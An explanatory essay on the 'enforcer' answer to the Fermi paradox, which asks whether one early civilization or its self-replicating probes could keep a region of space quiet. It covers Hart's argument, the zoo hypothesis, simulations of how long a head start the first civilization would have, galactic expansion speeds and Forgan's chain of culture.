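# Could one early civilization keep a whole region of space quiet?

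## The quiet sky and the idea of a single enforcer

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the reasons to expect many civilizations in the universe and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, Fermi supposed that interstellar travel was not feasible, or that travellers had never come across Earth. The astronomer Michael Hart turned the question into an argument in 1975.

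The main reasons to expect other civilizations are the number of stars and their ages. The Milky Way has between 200 and 400 billion stars, many older than the Sun. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Moore (2022) sees no reason why planets like Earth could not have formed billions of years earlier. A civilization on one of those planets could have arisen before the first animals appeared on Earth.

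Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. Visitors may have come in the past, but none stayed. He then estimated how long an expanding species would need to get here. He assumed that its ships fly at a tenth of the speed of light, which requires fusion-powered ships to leave with about nine times their own weight in fuel. The species settles the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and each colony later sends out its own expeditions. If nobody pauses between voyages, the frontier crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If the pauses last as long as the voyages, the crossing takes roughly twice as long.

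Hart rounded the time up to 2 million years. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, or 5,000 such periods. If other civilizations exist but have not had time to reach us, then the first spacefaring species took about 5,000 periods to appear and the second followed within one. Hart thought this would be a remarkable coincidence. His argument does not depend much on the engine he chose, because a spread a hundred times slower would still take only about 2 percent of the galaxy's age. He concluded that humans are probably the first civilization in the galaxy.

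The usual reply is that other civilizations exist but choose to stay at home. Hart answered with an invented planet, Vega III, whose inhabitants might not have come in 600,000 BC because they cared only for spiritual contemplation. But cultures change, and the Vegans of 599,000 BC or 598,000 BC might have been more curious about space. Even if the Vegans never changed, that would not stop the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius or Altair from coming. A motive for staying at home has to hold for every species, at all times after it learns to fly between stars. Hart remarked that a restraint that worked 90 percent of the time would not be enough.

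Simple arithmetic supports his argument. If 100 civilizations each have a 90 percent chance of staying at home for good, the chance that all of them do is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. With 10,000 civilizations, each would need a better than 99.99 percent chance of staying at home for there to be a 50 percent chance that they all do.

With machines, the exception would need even fewer resources. The physicist Frank Tipler added to Hart's case the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. If every probe makes two more and then stops, 37 rounds of copying turn one probe into about 275 billion, roughly one for each star in the galaxy. The makers have to build only the first, so a dissenting faction or a single rich eccentric could launch it even if the rest of the civilization preferred contemplation.

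This arithmetic assumes that each civilization decides for itself. If one appeared early enough and could decide for the others, their motives would matter much less.

A civilization is loud if it expands or changes its surroundings enough for distant observers to notice, and quiet if they could not detect it, whatever its size. A species that never leaves its planet may be quiet without trying, but a network of machines spanning the galaxy would have to make an effort to avoid detection. One possible explanation for the puzzling absence of loud civilizations is an enforcer, meaning an early civilization, or the machines it left, that stops later civilizations from becoming loud.

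### From the zoo to the enforcer

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote an essay called "The Human Preserve", in which "Chief Entities" keep order in a galactic zoo that self-replicating machines would otherwise have overrun long ago. This is close to the idea of an enforcer, but the version that entered the scientific literature was milder. Ball (1973), in *The Zoo Hypothesis*, suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and has set the Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo. More generally, the zoo hypothesis is that others know of humanity and deliberately avoid contact. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, quotes Ball's prediction that humans will never find these others because "they do not want to be found" and have the technology to make sure of it.

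Ball's "they" refers to more than one civilization, and all of them have to keep away. Hart therefore grouped his idea with the contemplative Vegans and rejected both for the same reason. He also complained that nobody had proposed a way to test the zoo hypothesis.

Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford, approached the question hoping for contact. The website Centauri Dreams traces his thinking from a 1960 paper in *Nature* to his 1974 book *The Galactic Club*. In the paper, advanced societies station probes at promising stars to wait for somebody to build a radio. The book is about a network of civilizations that humans might one day join. This scheme doesn't forbid anything, but it includes two things an enforcer would need: an old order already in place when a newcomer arrives, and machines already stationed in the newcomer's system.

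Bracewell (1982) supplied the idea of pre-emption in *Preemption of the Galaxy by the First Advanced Civilization*, a chapter that Zuckerman and Hart reprinted in *Extraterrestrials* (1995). He first asked why no tree kangaroo came down to the Australian savannah, stood upright and began hunting in groups. Whatever held the kangaroo back in the past, it has no chance now, because humans are everywhere. People could walk from Africa to California in far less time than intelligence would take to evolve in California. For the same reason, Mars may one day have inhabitants, but they will not have evolved there. Bracewell applied the same comparison to the galaxy. At moderate speeds, humans could reach its centre in much less than the 3.5 billion years he gave for their evolution on Earth.

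From this, Bracewell suggested that humans may be the first intelligent species in the galaxy and its future population. He offered this as one of several possibilities and did not choose among them. In this scenario, pre-emption has not happened yet. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Alexander Berezin, argues more grimly that the first civilization to expand leaves no room for others, and that we must be the first because the Earth is still intact. The enforcer argument uses Bracewell's comparison of times to reach the opposite conclusion, that another civilization has already pre-empted the galaxy and caused the silence. Bracewell's chapter supports the claim that a first civilization could get everywhere in time, but not the claim that one has done so and is hiding.

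*The Great Silence* (Brin 1983), a survey of the debate by the astronomer and novelist David Brin, explains more clearly how pre-emption could lead to silence. One of his scenarios concerns deadly probes, self-replicating machines that destroy other civilizations or prevent them from arising. Brin points out that releasing them once would be enough to make silence the normal condition of the galaxy, whatever other civilizations preferred. His popular essay *Xenology* adds that a civilization might release such machines by accident, so an enforcer need not have a deliberate policy, or even living makers.

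Brin also described a gentler possibility, in a passage that Science Frontiers reproduces. He imagines a long-lived elder culture that taught later spacefarers to respect the hidden potential of young life, so that the quiet around the Earth is like that of a nursery where the adults keep their voices down. Deadly probes are a more robust explanation because they would work even if later spacefarers forgot or rejected such teaching.

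Martyn Fogg's 1987 interdict hypothesis is an example of the gentle version. In it, established civilizations leave some worlds undisturbed, as nature preserves that generate information. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, treats such arrangements as treaties that civilizations have to agree on and police. A single message or spacecraft from a dissenter breaks the interdict, and Hart's objection applies again.

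In *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, Hair (2011) considered the case in which all other civilizations follow the lead of the first. He compared a later civilization to a child born into a world that already has customs and laws. He also used a simulation to argue that the first civilization could have had the galaxy to itself for a very long time. In *Spatio-Temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis*, Forgan (2011) explained that the zoo hypothesis needs convergence, meaning that independent civilizations all behave alike, and that a first civilization present when each later one emerges can guide them toward a common culture.

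Influence of that kind is still weaker than enforcement. A child born under a law may break it, and whether the law holds then depends on the police. The question is still being discussed. Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch ask in the title of a paper whether the apparent absence of others is down to the zoo hypothesis "or nothing", and Centauri Dreams discusses that paper in *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024).

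### The argument in six premises

Put together, these pieces give an argument with six premises.

1. One civilization appeared long before the second. The time between the two is its head start. If several appeared close together, none could simply impose its will on the rest, and they would have to agree or fight.

2. It spread its machines through a large volume of space, its domain, before later civilizations there began to expand. Outside the domain the argument explains nothing, and any loud civilization out there remains a problem for it.

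3. It can stop every breakout. A breakout is a young civilization launching self-replicating probes that the enforcer fails to stop, and one is enough to start a rival expansion.

4. It has lasted, with its purpose intact, from the time it took control until now. Its parts may lie tens of thousands of light-years from one another, so that a question and its answer take longer than all of recorded human history.

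5. It has stayed hidden. Human telescopes have found no trace of it among the stars, and nobody has found its machines in the solar system.

6. It tolerates beings like humans, at least so far. Whatever its rule is, the rule allowed the Earth to produce animals, then radio, then spacecraft.

Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A civilization could have a head start of 100 million years and never leave its own planet. Another could control the whole galaxy but give off so much waste heat that astronomers would have noticed it decades ago. A third could stay hidden and catch every probe for 50 million years, then split into rival factions that start expanding.

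The premises are therefore much less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. For illustration, if each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 26 percent chance. The real probabilities are unknown, and raising one can lower another. For example, an enforcer that keeps more machines at more stars will miss fewer launches but have more to hide.

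The fourth premise is suspect for a reason Hart had already given. He required a motive to hold for every species at all times. With an enforcer, not every species has to share the motive, because the enforcer can stop those that would rather expand, but its own motive must still last. The Vegans of 599,000 BC may still lose interest, and the whole silence now depends on them.

### Three policies

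"Stops later civilizations from becoming loud" covers very different conduct, and the six premises are not equally hard for each kind.

An enforcer might prevent life or intelligence from arising at all. Bracewell wrote that humans do this on Earth, where signs of intelligence in another species would bring "immediate retribution". Prevention need not be hostile, since settling every suitable planet would have the same effect, even unintentionally. It is also easy to police, because life without technology cannot launch probes. The sixth premise is a problem for this policy, because Earth has had life for billions of years and a technological species for some time. An enforcer with this policy must have missed Earth or made an exception.

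The enforcer might instead wait and destroy civilizations once they appear. In Brin's scenario, the victims die shortly after they discover radio. This is easier to reconcile with life surviving on Earth, since humans have used radio for little more than a century and a probe may not have detected our signals yet, or may still be on its way. The motive is harder to explain, because a machine that had reached a planetary system and sterilized it could, with little extra effort, settle there, build more machines and keep rivals out. If it did that everywhere, the enforcer would risk becoming loud itself.

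The remaining policy is to let civilizations live but forbid them to expand. Ball's wilderness area and Brin's nursery both fit it. It is the only one of the policies under which the galaxy could now hold as many civilizations as the optimists estimate and still be quiet. Under prevention or destruction, the galaxy is quiet because few civilizations exist.

Letting other civilizations live also takes the most work. The enforcer has to watch every inhabited system for as long as anyone lives there, while the inhabitants keep learning. A ban on starships is not enough, because a civilization confined to one planetary system can still build a powerful radio beacon, or surround its star with so many solar collectors that the change is visible from far away. The enforcer would have to forbid those too, or hide them.

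## How long the first civilization would have had the galaxy to itself

Hart allowed 2 million years for crossing the galaxy. By that estimate, a head start of 5 million years might be just enough for an enforcer, and one of several hundred million years would leave room for long delays.

Nobody knows when other civilizations arose, or whether any did, so Hair estimated the head start by assuming a distribution for their arrival times. His simulation uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve, and about two-thirds of arrivals fall within one standard deviation of the average date. For each setting, Hair drew a set of dates 100 times and recorded the time between the first and second arrivals.

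With 10 civilizations and a spread of 1,500 million years, the average wait was 514 million years. Raising the number of civilizations to 10,000 cut the wait only to 310 million years. Hair then kept the 10,000 civilizations and narrowed the spread. The average wait fell to 246 million years with a spread of 1,000 million years, and to 159 million years with a spread of 650 million. Even the shortest wait is about 80 times Hart's 2 million years.

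Only the earliest arrivals enjoy such gaps. By the hundredth civilization, the wait for the next had shrunk to about 3 million years.

### Why the first two arrivals lie far apart

If ten thousand civilizations arise over a few billion years, with a spread of 1,000 million years, a new one appears about every 250,000 years near the average date. But the bell curve falls off so steeply that very few appear at its early end. Human height follows a similar pattern. A large city has thousands of people within a millimetre of the average, but its tallest resident is usually noticeably taller than the second tallest.

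For large numbers there is a simple approximation, in which s is the spread, N is the number of civilizations and ln is the natural logarithm:

average gap ≈ s / √(2 ln N)

The Mathematics Stack Exchange thread *does exceptionalism persist as sample size gets large* derives the formula. Suppose one more civilization joins the N − 1 already drawn. It has a 1 in N chance of being the earliest, and if it is, it moves the earliest date back by the gap between first and second. The average gap is therefore N times the average shift from one extra draw. The earliest date is on average about s√(2 ln N) before the average date, and one extra draw shifts it by about s / (N√(2 ln N)). Multiplying that shift by N gives an average gap of about s / √(2 ln N).

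The gap depends only weakly on the number of civilizations, N, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of N's logarithm. Going from 10 civilizations to 10,000 quadruples the logarithm, which halves the gap. For 10,000 civilizations and a spread of 1,000 million years, the formula gives 233 million years, close to Hair's 246 million.

Later gaps shrink much faster. For independent draws from a bell curve, the gap after the kth value is about 1/k of the first gap (Moloney, Ozogány and Rácz, 2011, *Order statistics of 1/f^α signals*). The gap after the 100th civilization would therefore be about a hundredth of Hair's 246 or 310 million years, which is 2.5 or 3.1 million years and agrees with his simulation.

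The approximation is poor for small N, but an exact integral gives the expected gap for any number of draws. The table compares both with Hair's averages, in millions of years.

| Spread | Civilizations | Hair's average gap | Approximate formula | Exact expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 10 | 514 | 699 | 806 |
| 1,500 | 100 | 449 | 494 | 539 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 374 | 404 | 431 |
| 1,500 | 10,000 | 310 | 349 | 369 |
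| 1,000 | 10,000 | 246 | 233 | 246 |
| 650 | 10,000 | 159 | 151 | 160 |

The last two rows agree almost perfectly, but the first does not. A standard table, *Expected values of normal order statistics*, puts the two most extreme of ten draws at 1.539 and 1.001 spreads from the average. The difference is 0.537 of a spread, or 806 million years, while Hair gives 514 million. An average over 100 runs would typically miss the true value by about 70 million years, so chance is very unlikely to explain a shortfall of almost 300 million. The next three rows are 13 to 17 percent low. Chance could explain any one of them, but it is odd that all three are low.

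Hair's program may have excluded very early dates when the spread was large, which would shorten the gaps. But this should have the most effect with 10,000 civilizations, where the first arrival is earliest, and the largest error is with 10, so the cause remains unclear. The error does not weaken the enforcer argument, because the correct head start is longer than the one Hair reported.

The gap also varies widely around his averages. For large N it roughly follows an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and a few very long ones pull up the mean. If the mean is 246 million years, half of all galaxies would have a head start below 171 million, about 4 percent would have one below 10 million, and just under 1 percent would have one below Hart's 2 million. Among 100 simulated galaxies, the shortest gap should typically be 2 or 3 million years. A long head start is therefore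 likely under Hair's assumptions, but our own galaxy may not have had one.

### If life has to pass several unlikely stages

The weak point in Hair's argument is the bell curve, because the result depends on the curve's early tail, for which nobody has any data.

It can also produce impossible dates. With 10,000 civilizations and a spread of 1.5 billion years, the first arises on average 5.8 billion years before the mean date. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver estimated that the typical Earth-like planet is 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. If such planets usually take as long as ours did to produce a civilization, the mean date was 1.8 billion years ago and the first civilization arose 7.6 billion years ago. Its planet would then have formed about 12 billion years ago, but Hart allowed only 10 billion years for the age of the whole galaxy.

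A better curve would start at zero, when the first habitable planets formed, and then rise. The hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983, produces a curve like this. A hard step is a stage that evolution must pass through but that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), Carter's candidates included the origin of the genetic code and the last advance in the brain.

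If one hard step takes 100 billion years on average, a planet has about a 1 percent chance of passing it within 1 billion years and about a 2 percent chance within 2 billion. The chance of passing one step grows in proportion to the time available, and the chance of passing n such steps in a row grows with the nth power of that time. With six steps, a planet that has twice as long is 64 times as likely to succeed. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a cell must acquire several rare mutations before it becomes a tumour.

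Robin Hanson and three colleagues, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that a power law of this kind also holds roughly for whole galaxies, whose planets form at different times. They use it for a model of civilizations that expand visibly, but it also yields a head start. If N civilizations should appear by time T, then N(t/T)ⁿ should appear by an earlier time t. It follows that the first arrives on average at

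T × N^(−1/n) × Γ(1 + 1/n)

where Γ is the gamma function, which here only contributes a factor between 0.88 and 1. The average wait for the second civilization is the first one's arrival time divided by n. The next table applies this to a period of 10 billion years, again with gaps in millions of years.

| Hard steps | 10 civilizations | 10,000 civilizations | 1 million civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
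| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1,380 | 138 | 30 |
| 6 | 1,050 | 333 | 155 |
| 12 | 660 | 371 | 253 |

For 10,000 civilizations and three or more steps, the head start is about as long as in Hair's results. His conclusion therefore requires an early period in which civilizations are very rare and become more common at an accelerating rate, but not a bell curve. With a single step, civilizations appear at a steady rate from the start, and the head start falls to a million years. Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang (2017), in *Spacings Around An Order Statistic*, prove a related result about how much the shape of the distribution matters. Near the end of a bell curve, successive gaps behave like independent exponential waits once each is suitably scaled. Near a sharp edge like the one at time zero, that independence generally fails.

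Estimates of the number of steps come from the history of the Earth. If all the steps happened here, the wait for each step and the time left over at the end should be equal on average. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) gives the expected time of the last of n steps as a fraction n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. Hanson and colleagues take that period to be 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which suggests 3.9 steps. Life's first appearance, after about 0.4 billion years, suggests 12.5. They settle on 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. The two estimates differ by a factor of three and come from a single planet, but anywhere in that range the head start for 10,000 civilizations exceeds 100 million years.

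The larger problem is that there may be no hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that each stage followed once the environment allowed it, as the Earth's surface gradually became suitable for more demanding kinds of life. Intelligence would then be likely to evolve, but only after a long time.

If they are right, the head start depends on how early the first suitable planets formed and how much the pace of change varies between planets. In the extreme case, where every planet takes equally long to produce a civilization and new planets form at a steady rate, ten thousand civilizations would appear about a million years apart, as in the single-step row. Real planets surely differ, but nobody has measured by how much.

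### Brakke's version with many ordinary steps

Several steps can give the first civilization a long head start even if none of them is especially hard. Brakke (1998), in *Statistics of Space Aliens*, assumed that planetary systems form at a constant rate and that each must then pass through a series of random events, such as the first life or the first cells with a nucleus. His typical case has 32 events that take an average of 100 million years each, so a civilization takes about 3.2 billion years on average to appear. The first civilization gets its head start by being lucky at many of these stages.

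If a million such systems formed over 10 billion years, the average gap between the first two civilizations is 76.6 million years. That is less than half of Hair's shortest average, partly because the sum of 32 short waits varies less than one might expect, with a spread of 566 million years. The sum also varies less on the early side than a bell curve does.

Adding systems changes the average gap little, and a trillion systems instead of a million would still leave one of 32 million years. The number of events matters much more. If Brakke's million systems each faced a single event with an average wait of 3.2 billion years, the average gap would be only about 3.5 million years.

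Brakke expected any spacefaring civilization to surround its stars with solar collectors, saw no sign of them, and inferred that humans are first. He then calculated that we could expect to wait at least 10 billion years for another civilization. This is far longer than 76.6 million years because it starts from the added premise that nobody arrived before us in 10 billion years. If so, civilizations probably take much longer to evolve than ours did, and the next one will need similar luck. The longer estimate applies only if we are first, so an enforcer's head start has to come from the shorter gaps.

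### If a catastrophe resets every planet at once

This section has so far assumed that the timing of evolution on each planet is independent. If something interrupted evolution across the galaxy at once, many planets would start again together, and their civilizations could also appear together.

*An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (Annis, 1999) proposed that gamma-ray bursts, seconds-long flashes of radiation from exploding or colliding stars, prevented civilizations from arising until recently. Annis assumed that each burst kills most land life throughout the galaxy, perhaps by destroying ozone layers, and that land animals need about 200 million years to produce intelligence. He estimated that a galaxy has had a burst every 3 million years on average, but that the rate has declined to about one every 220 million years in the Milky Way today. In this model, bursts are now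 rare enough for intelligence to evolve between them, and civilizations should be appearing all over the galaxy at about the same time.

This would make the head start 50 times shorter, because the gap in the hard-steps formula is proportional to the time available, which falls from 10 billion years to 200 million. For 10,000 civilizations and six steps, the gap drops from 333 million years to 6.7 million. That would still be enough time to cross the galaxy at Hart's speeds, but not at the slower pace Annis preferred, which takes 100 million years. Consistent with this, Annis expected several civilizations to be spreading already.

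Vukotić and Ćirković simulated the idea in *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007). They gave each planet a random time for evolving intelligence, from 100 million to 10 million billion years, and let each burst reset a planet's clock with a fixed probability. When that probability was 99 percent, many planets had closely matched histories. They concluded that planets at our stage may be "rare in time, not in space". Their simulation shows that strong resets can synchronize planets, but they assumed the strength of the resets.

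Even if Annis was right about the bursts, the first civilization could still have had a head start. If the bursts came at random and became less frequent at the rate he chose, the past 2.5 billion years would have contained three or four gaps of at least 200 million years, with perhaps one more before that. A civilization could have arisen in any of them. Annis thought an advanced civilization would probably survive a burst, in which case the next one would have extended its lead by setting back potential rivals while leaving it unharmed.

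The evidence for galaxy-wide resets is also weak. *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe* (Piran and Jimenez, 2014) found that the danger depends strongly on location. A lethal gamma-ray burst is 95 percent likely within 13,000 light-years of the galactic centre, and less than 50 percent likely beyond about 33,000. The paper put the chance that one hit the Earth in the past 500 million years at 50 percent. The review *Galactic Effects on Habitability* (2018) reports a much lower estimate by the astronomer Michael Gowanlock, in which bursts sterilized very few of the galaxy's stars in the past billion years.

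More recent work has not settled the matter. *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) considers a possible population of bursts with very narrow beams, which could cause a mass extinction about every 500 million years everywhere in the galaxy. But a narrow beam hits only the planets in its path, so different planets would be hit at different times. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) finds much smaller danger zones than earlier work and places the Earth well outside them, with about 0.35 lethal bursts expected in 200 million years.

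Separate local disasters delay some planets and not others. This spreads out the dates when civilizations appear and tends to lengthen the first one's head start, whereas a shared disaster tends to shorten it.

### The first to arise may not be the one that counts

Hair counts the time from when the first civilization appears. But to keep a region quiet, that civilization would also have had to survive and expand, and it may have died out after 10,000 years or never left its planet.

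Suppose 10,000 civilizations arise, with a spread of 1 billion years in when they appear, and one in 100 lasts and expands. The first to do so appears on average 1.3 billion years after the first civilization of any kind, and about 100 others come before it. Some of those may still survive on their home planets when it begins to expand.

The would-be enforcer then has a head start of no more than about 3 million years over the next civilization of any kind, as in Hair's results for the hundredth arrival. Its head start over the next one that would last and expand if left alone is about 360 million years, because there are only 100 such civilizations and the gap between the first two is correspondingly wide. It would therefore have neighbours long before it met a serious rival.

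A delay can also change which civilization expands first. If the first one able to expand stays home for 10 million years and the second leaves immediately, the second leaves first whenever the gap between them is less than 10 million years. With an average gap of 360 million years, this happens about 3 percent of the time. A delay of 100 million years would raise this to about 24 percent. Even an early start is useful only where the first civilization's influence arrives before the newcomers do, as Forgan objected to Hair.

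## Whether its influence would reach later civilizations in time

The galactic habitable zone is the ring of the Milky Way that astronomers consider most suitable for complex life. Its edges are uncertain. Duncan Forgan, whose simulations are the main objection to Hair's argument, put the outer edge 9 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre in one paper and 10 in another. A kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years, so the larger ring is 20 kiloparsecs, or about 65,000 light-years, across.

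A civilization in the ring would have to reach at most 65,000 light-years to influence all the others. Light takes 65,000 years to travel that far. A probe takes 650,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light, 6.5 million years at a hundredth and 65 million years at a thousandth. All of these times are well below the average gap of 246 million years that Hair found between the first two civilizations, assuming 10,000 civilizations whose arrival times have a spread of 1 billion years.

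*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light would cross the galaxy's 100,000-light-year-wide disk in 10 million years. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) estimates that a planned settlement of a galaxy like ours, starting near the centre and spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, would take about 500,000 years. The second estimate assumes that settling a site and building new probes there takes relatively little time.

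### Stops along the way

Pauses can matter more than the speed of the ships. In the model of Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, each settled system launches a probe at a nearby free system, then needs some time before it can launch another. If a probe flies at speed v over a distance d, and its destination needs a time T before it can launch in turn, the frontier advances at

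v × d / (d + vT)

The model averages this over hops of random length, up to the probe's maximum range. The table applies the formula to the 65,000-light-year zone, assuming a range of 10 light-years and plenty of suitable stars within that range. Crossing times are in millions of years.

| Probe speed (fraction of light speed) | No pauses | 100-year pauses | 1,000-year pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the limit) | 0.065 | 0.94 | 8.8 |
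| 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 65 | 66 | 75 |

If the probes pause for a thousand years at each stop, they spread only slightly faster when flying near the speed of light than at a tenth of it, because they spend nearly all their time stopped. At a thousandth of the speed of light, the flights take so long that the pauses add little to the total time.

The motion of stars would help a civilization spread even if its ships were very slow. Stars near the Sun drift past one another at about 30 kilometres per second, and the fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second, carrying any settlements with them. At that higher speed, a settlement would cross the whole galaxy in 300 million years, which Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues treat as an upper limit on the crossing time, whatever the speed or range of the probes. Crossing the 65,000-light-year zone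 at the same speed would take about 200 million years.

A frontier can cross the galaxy and still leave many stars behind it unvisited. But probes that keep doubling in number, like Tipler's, would fill 100 billion systems within the age of the galaxy unless each doubling took more than about 270 million years.

In a simulation by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman, described in Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), ships flew at a hundredth of the speed of light. The frontier of settlement moved at only about a quarter of that speed, because colonies competed for the same new worlds and some settlers turned back to fill gaps. Hair and Hedman still expected a civilization to spread through the galaxy in less than 50 million years. The largest gap inside settled space was about 30 light-years across.

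Expansion is even slower in some models. In *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022), settlers wait for other stars to pass close by, and the expansion takes 2 billion years in several of the scenarios. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) assumes that each world founds one settlement every 100,000 years, to keep a few neighbours close enough to trade information conveniently. Although no world plans to fill the galaxy, it is nearly full after a billion years.

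A civilization that spread this slowly would almost always find others already there. If the average gap between civilizations is 246 million years, the chance that the second appears within a billion years of the first is about 98 percent. But the settlers in these models spread slowly because they are in no hurry. A civilization that wanted to arrive before any rival would have a reason to launch more often, so the slow models mainly describe one that decides to become an enforcer after it has spread.

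Settlements may also die. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that if they do, the galaxy can reach a steady state in which some systems are empty at any given time. In one example, where settlements last a million years and only 3 percent of systems are suitable, Earth would have about a one in ten chance of having gone unvisited for at least the past million years. A new civilization could arise in such an empty region without an enforcer noticing. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, suggests that a shortage of habitable planets matters less to machines, which do not need them.

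### Other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argued that a civilization able to fly between stars could also fly between galaxies, because the main difference is a longer wait. Their design starts with a 30-gram self-copying machine, though they also worked through a 500-ton version. Other machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, so the probes need to carry fuel only for slowing down.

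The fuel a probe needs for stopping limits how fast it can travel. Fission rockets could stop a probe travelling at half the speed of light, fusion rockets one at 80 percent and antimatter rockets one at 99 percent. Launching the small machines at every galaxy within reach would take at most six hours of the Sun's output. Launching the 500-ton machines would take up to 11,400 years of that output, which is still short by astronomical standards. At half the speed of light the probes could reach 116 million galaxies, and at 99 percent about 4.1 billion. The expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach.

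When it arrives, each machine builds its own solar swarm and launches probes directly at nearly every star in the new galaxy. Two or three rounds of copying are enough, so stops are few and nearly all of the delay is travel time. The same method would work inside the Milky Way, where it would remove most of the pauses in the table above.

Armstrong and Sandberg also ran the calculation backwards, to find how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now.

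| Departure | At half the speed of light | At 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.9 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.6 million | 17 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 77 million | 388 million |

An enforcer in the Milky Way could therefore have come from another galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a government might make the trip to keep its own dissidents from escaping, since it would have to get everywhere before they did. It could then leave unobtrusive "police probes" behind.

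Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust one of the weakest points of the design. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy a probe, so they allow 40 probes for each galaxy to make sure that one arrives. The number needed grows exponentially with the distance multiplied by the density of dust. If large grains were ten times as common, the most distant targets would need hundreds of trillions of probes each. They say that even leaving our local group of galaxies would become problematic. Their formula gives a milder result, because 40 probes would still be enough to reach a galaxy 1.3 billion light-years away, a tenth of their maximum distance.

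The hard-steps formula gives a rough idea of how large a region a single enforcer could reach before a second civilization arose there. With six steps and 10,000 civilizations per galaxy, the average wait between the first civilization and the second falls from 333 million years in one galaxy to about 130 million in a group of 300, because there are more places where a second could arise. A sphere containing 300 bright galaxies has a radius of almost 60 million light-years, which a probe at half the speed of light covers in about 115 million years. In a much larger sphere, the second civilization would often appear before the first one's probes arrived. Under these assumptions, the limit is therefore a few hundred galaxies, though it would be higher if civilizations were rarer.

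Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković are more optimistic about how large a region one civilization could dominate. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, they consider a billion-year lead ample for dominating the local supercluster, which contains thousands of galaxies. A lead that long is possible if civilizations are rare, but it is several times the average in Hair's results.

Kipping calculated how much of the universe expanding civilizations would have filled by now. His model uses only the speed of expansion, the date when expansions could first begin, and a constant rate at which galaxies start them. A galaxy stays untouched only if it starts no expansion itself and no earlier one began close enough to reach it. If expansions move at a tenth of the speed of light and could first begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full if one galaxy in a million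 had started one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough, because expanding ten times faster puts a thousand times more volume within reach. In the slower case, each expansion would cover about half a million galaxies on average, so the filled half of the universe would be divided among many separate civilizations.

### Forgan's chain of culture

In 2011, Forgan pointed out that Hair had counted the years between civilizations but not the distances. A civilization with a head start of 50,000 years cannot reach its nearest successor before that successor arises if the two are 60,000 light-years apart. Kipping later cited Forgan in discussing the zoo hypothesis, for the objection that a common culture across the galaxy is implausible given the galaxy's size and the finite speed of light.

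To combine the two, he defined a quantity H for each civilization and the next one to arise:

H = c² × (time between them)² − (distance between them)²

Here c is the speed of light, and Forgan calls a civilization intelligent once it can receive interstellar messages. If H is positive, a signal from the earlier civilization can arrive before the later one becomes intelligent. If H is zero, the signal arrives just as the later one becomes intelligent. If H is negative, the later civilization becomes intelligent before it has heard from the earlier one.

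Forgan imagined culture passing from each civilization to the next in a "chain of culture", which a single negative H breaks.

Forgan's simpler model scattered civilizations at random over a flat ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre. Their arrival times followed the same bell curves as Hair's, and he ran each of five settings 10,000 times. The first gap was sometimes as long as 2 billion years. But H swung rapidly between positive and negative values along the chain and averaged close to zero, so he concluded that no single culture would prevail.

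The second model was more realistic. It generated stars with masses, ages and chemical compositions like those in the Milky Way, gave some of them planets, and simulated how life evolved on each planet. Forgan ran it 30 times under strict conditions for complex life and also tried looser ones. Under the strict conditions, civilizations were few and some gaps reached 300 million years, but every run had at least one broken link. Under the looser conditions, there were far more civilizations, the typical gap was less than a million years, and H was negative nearly throughout.

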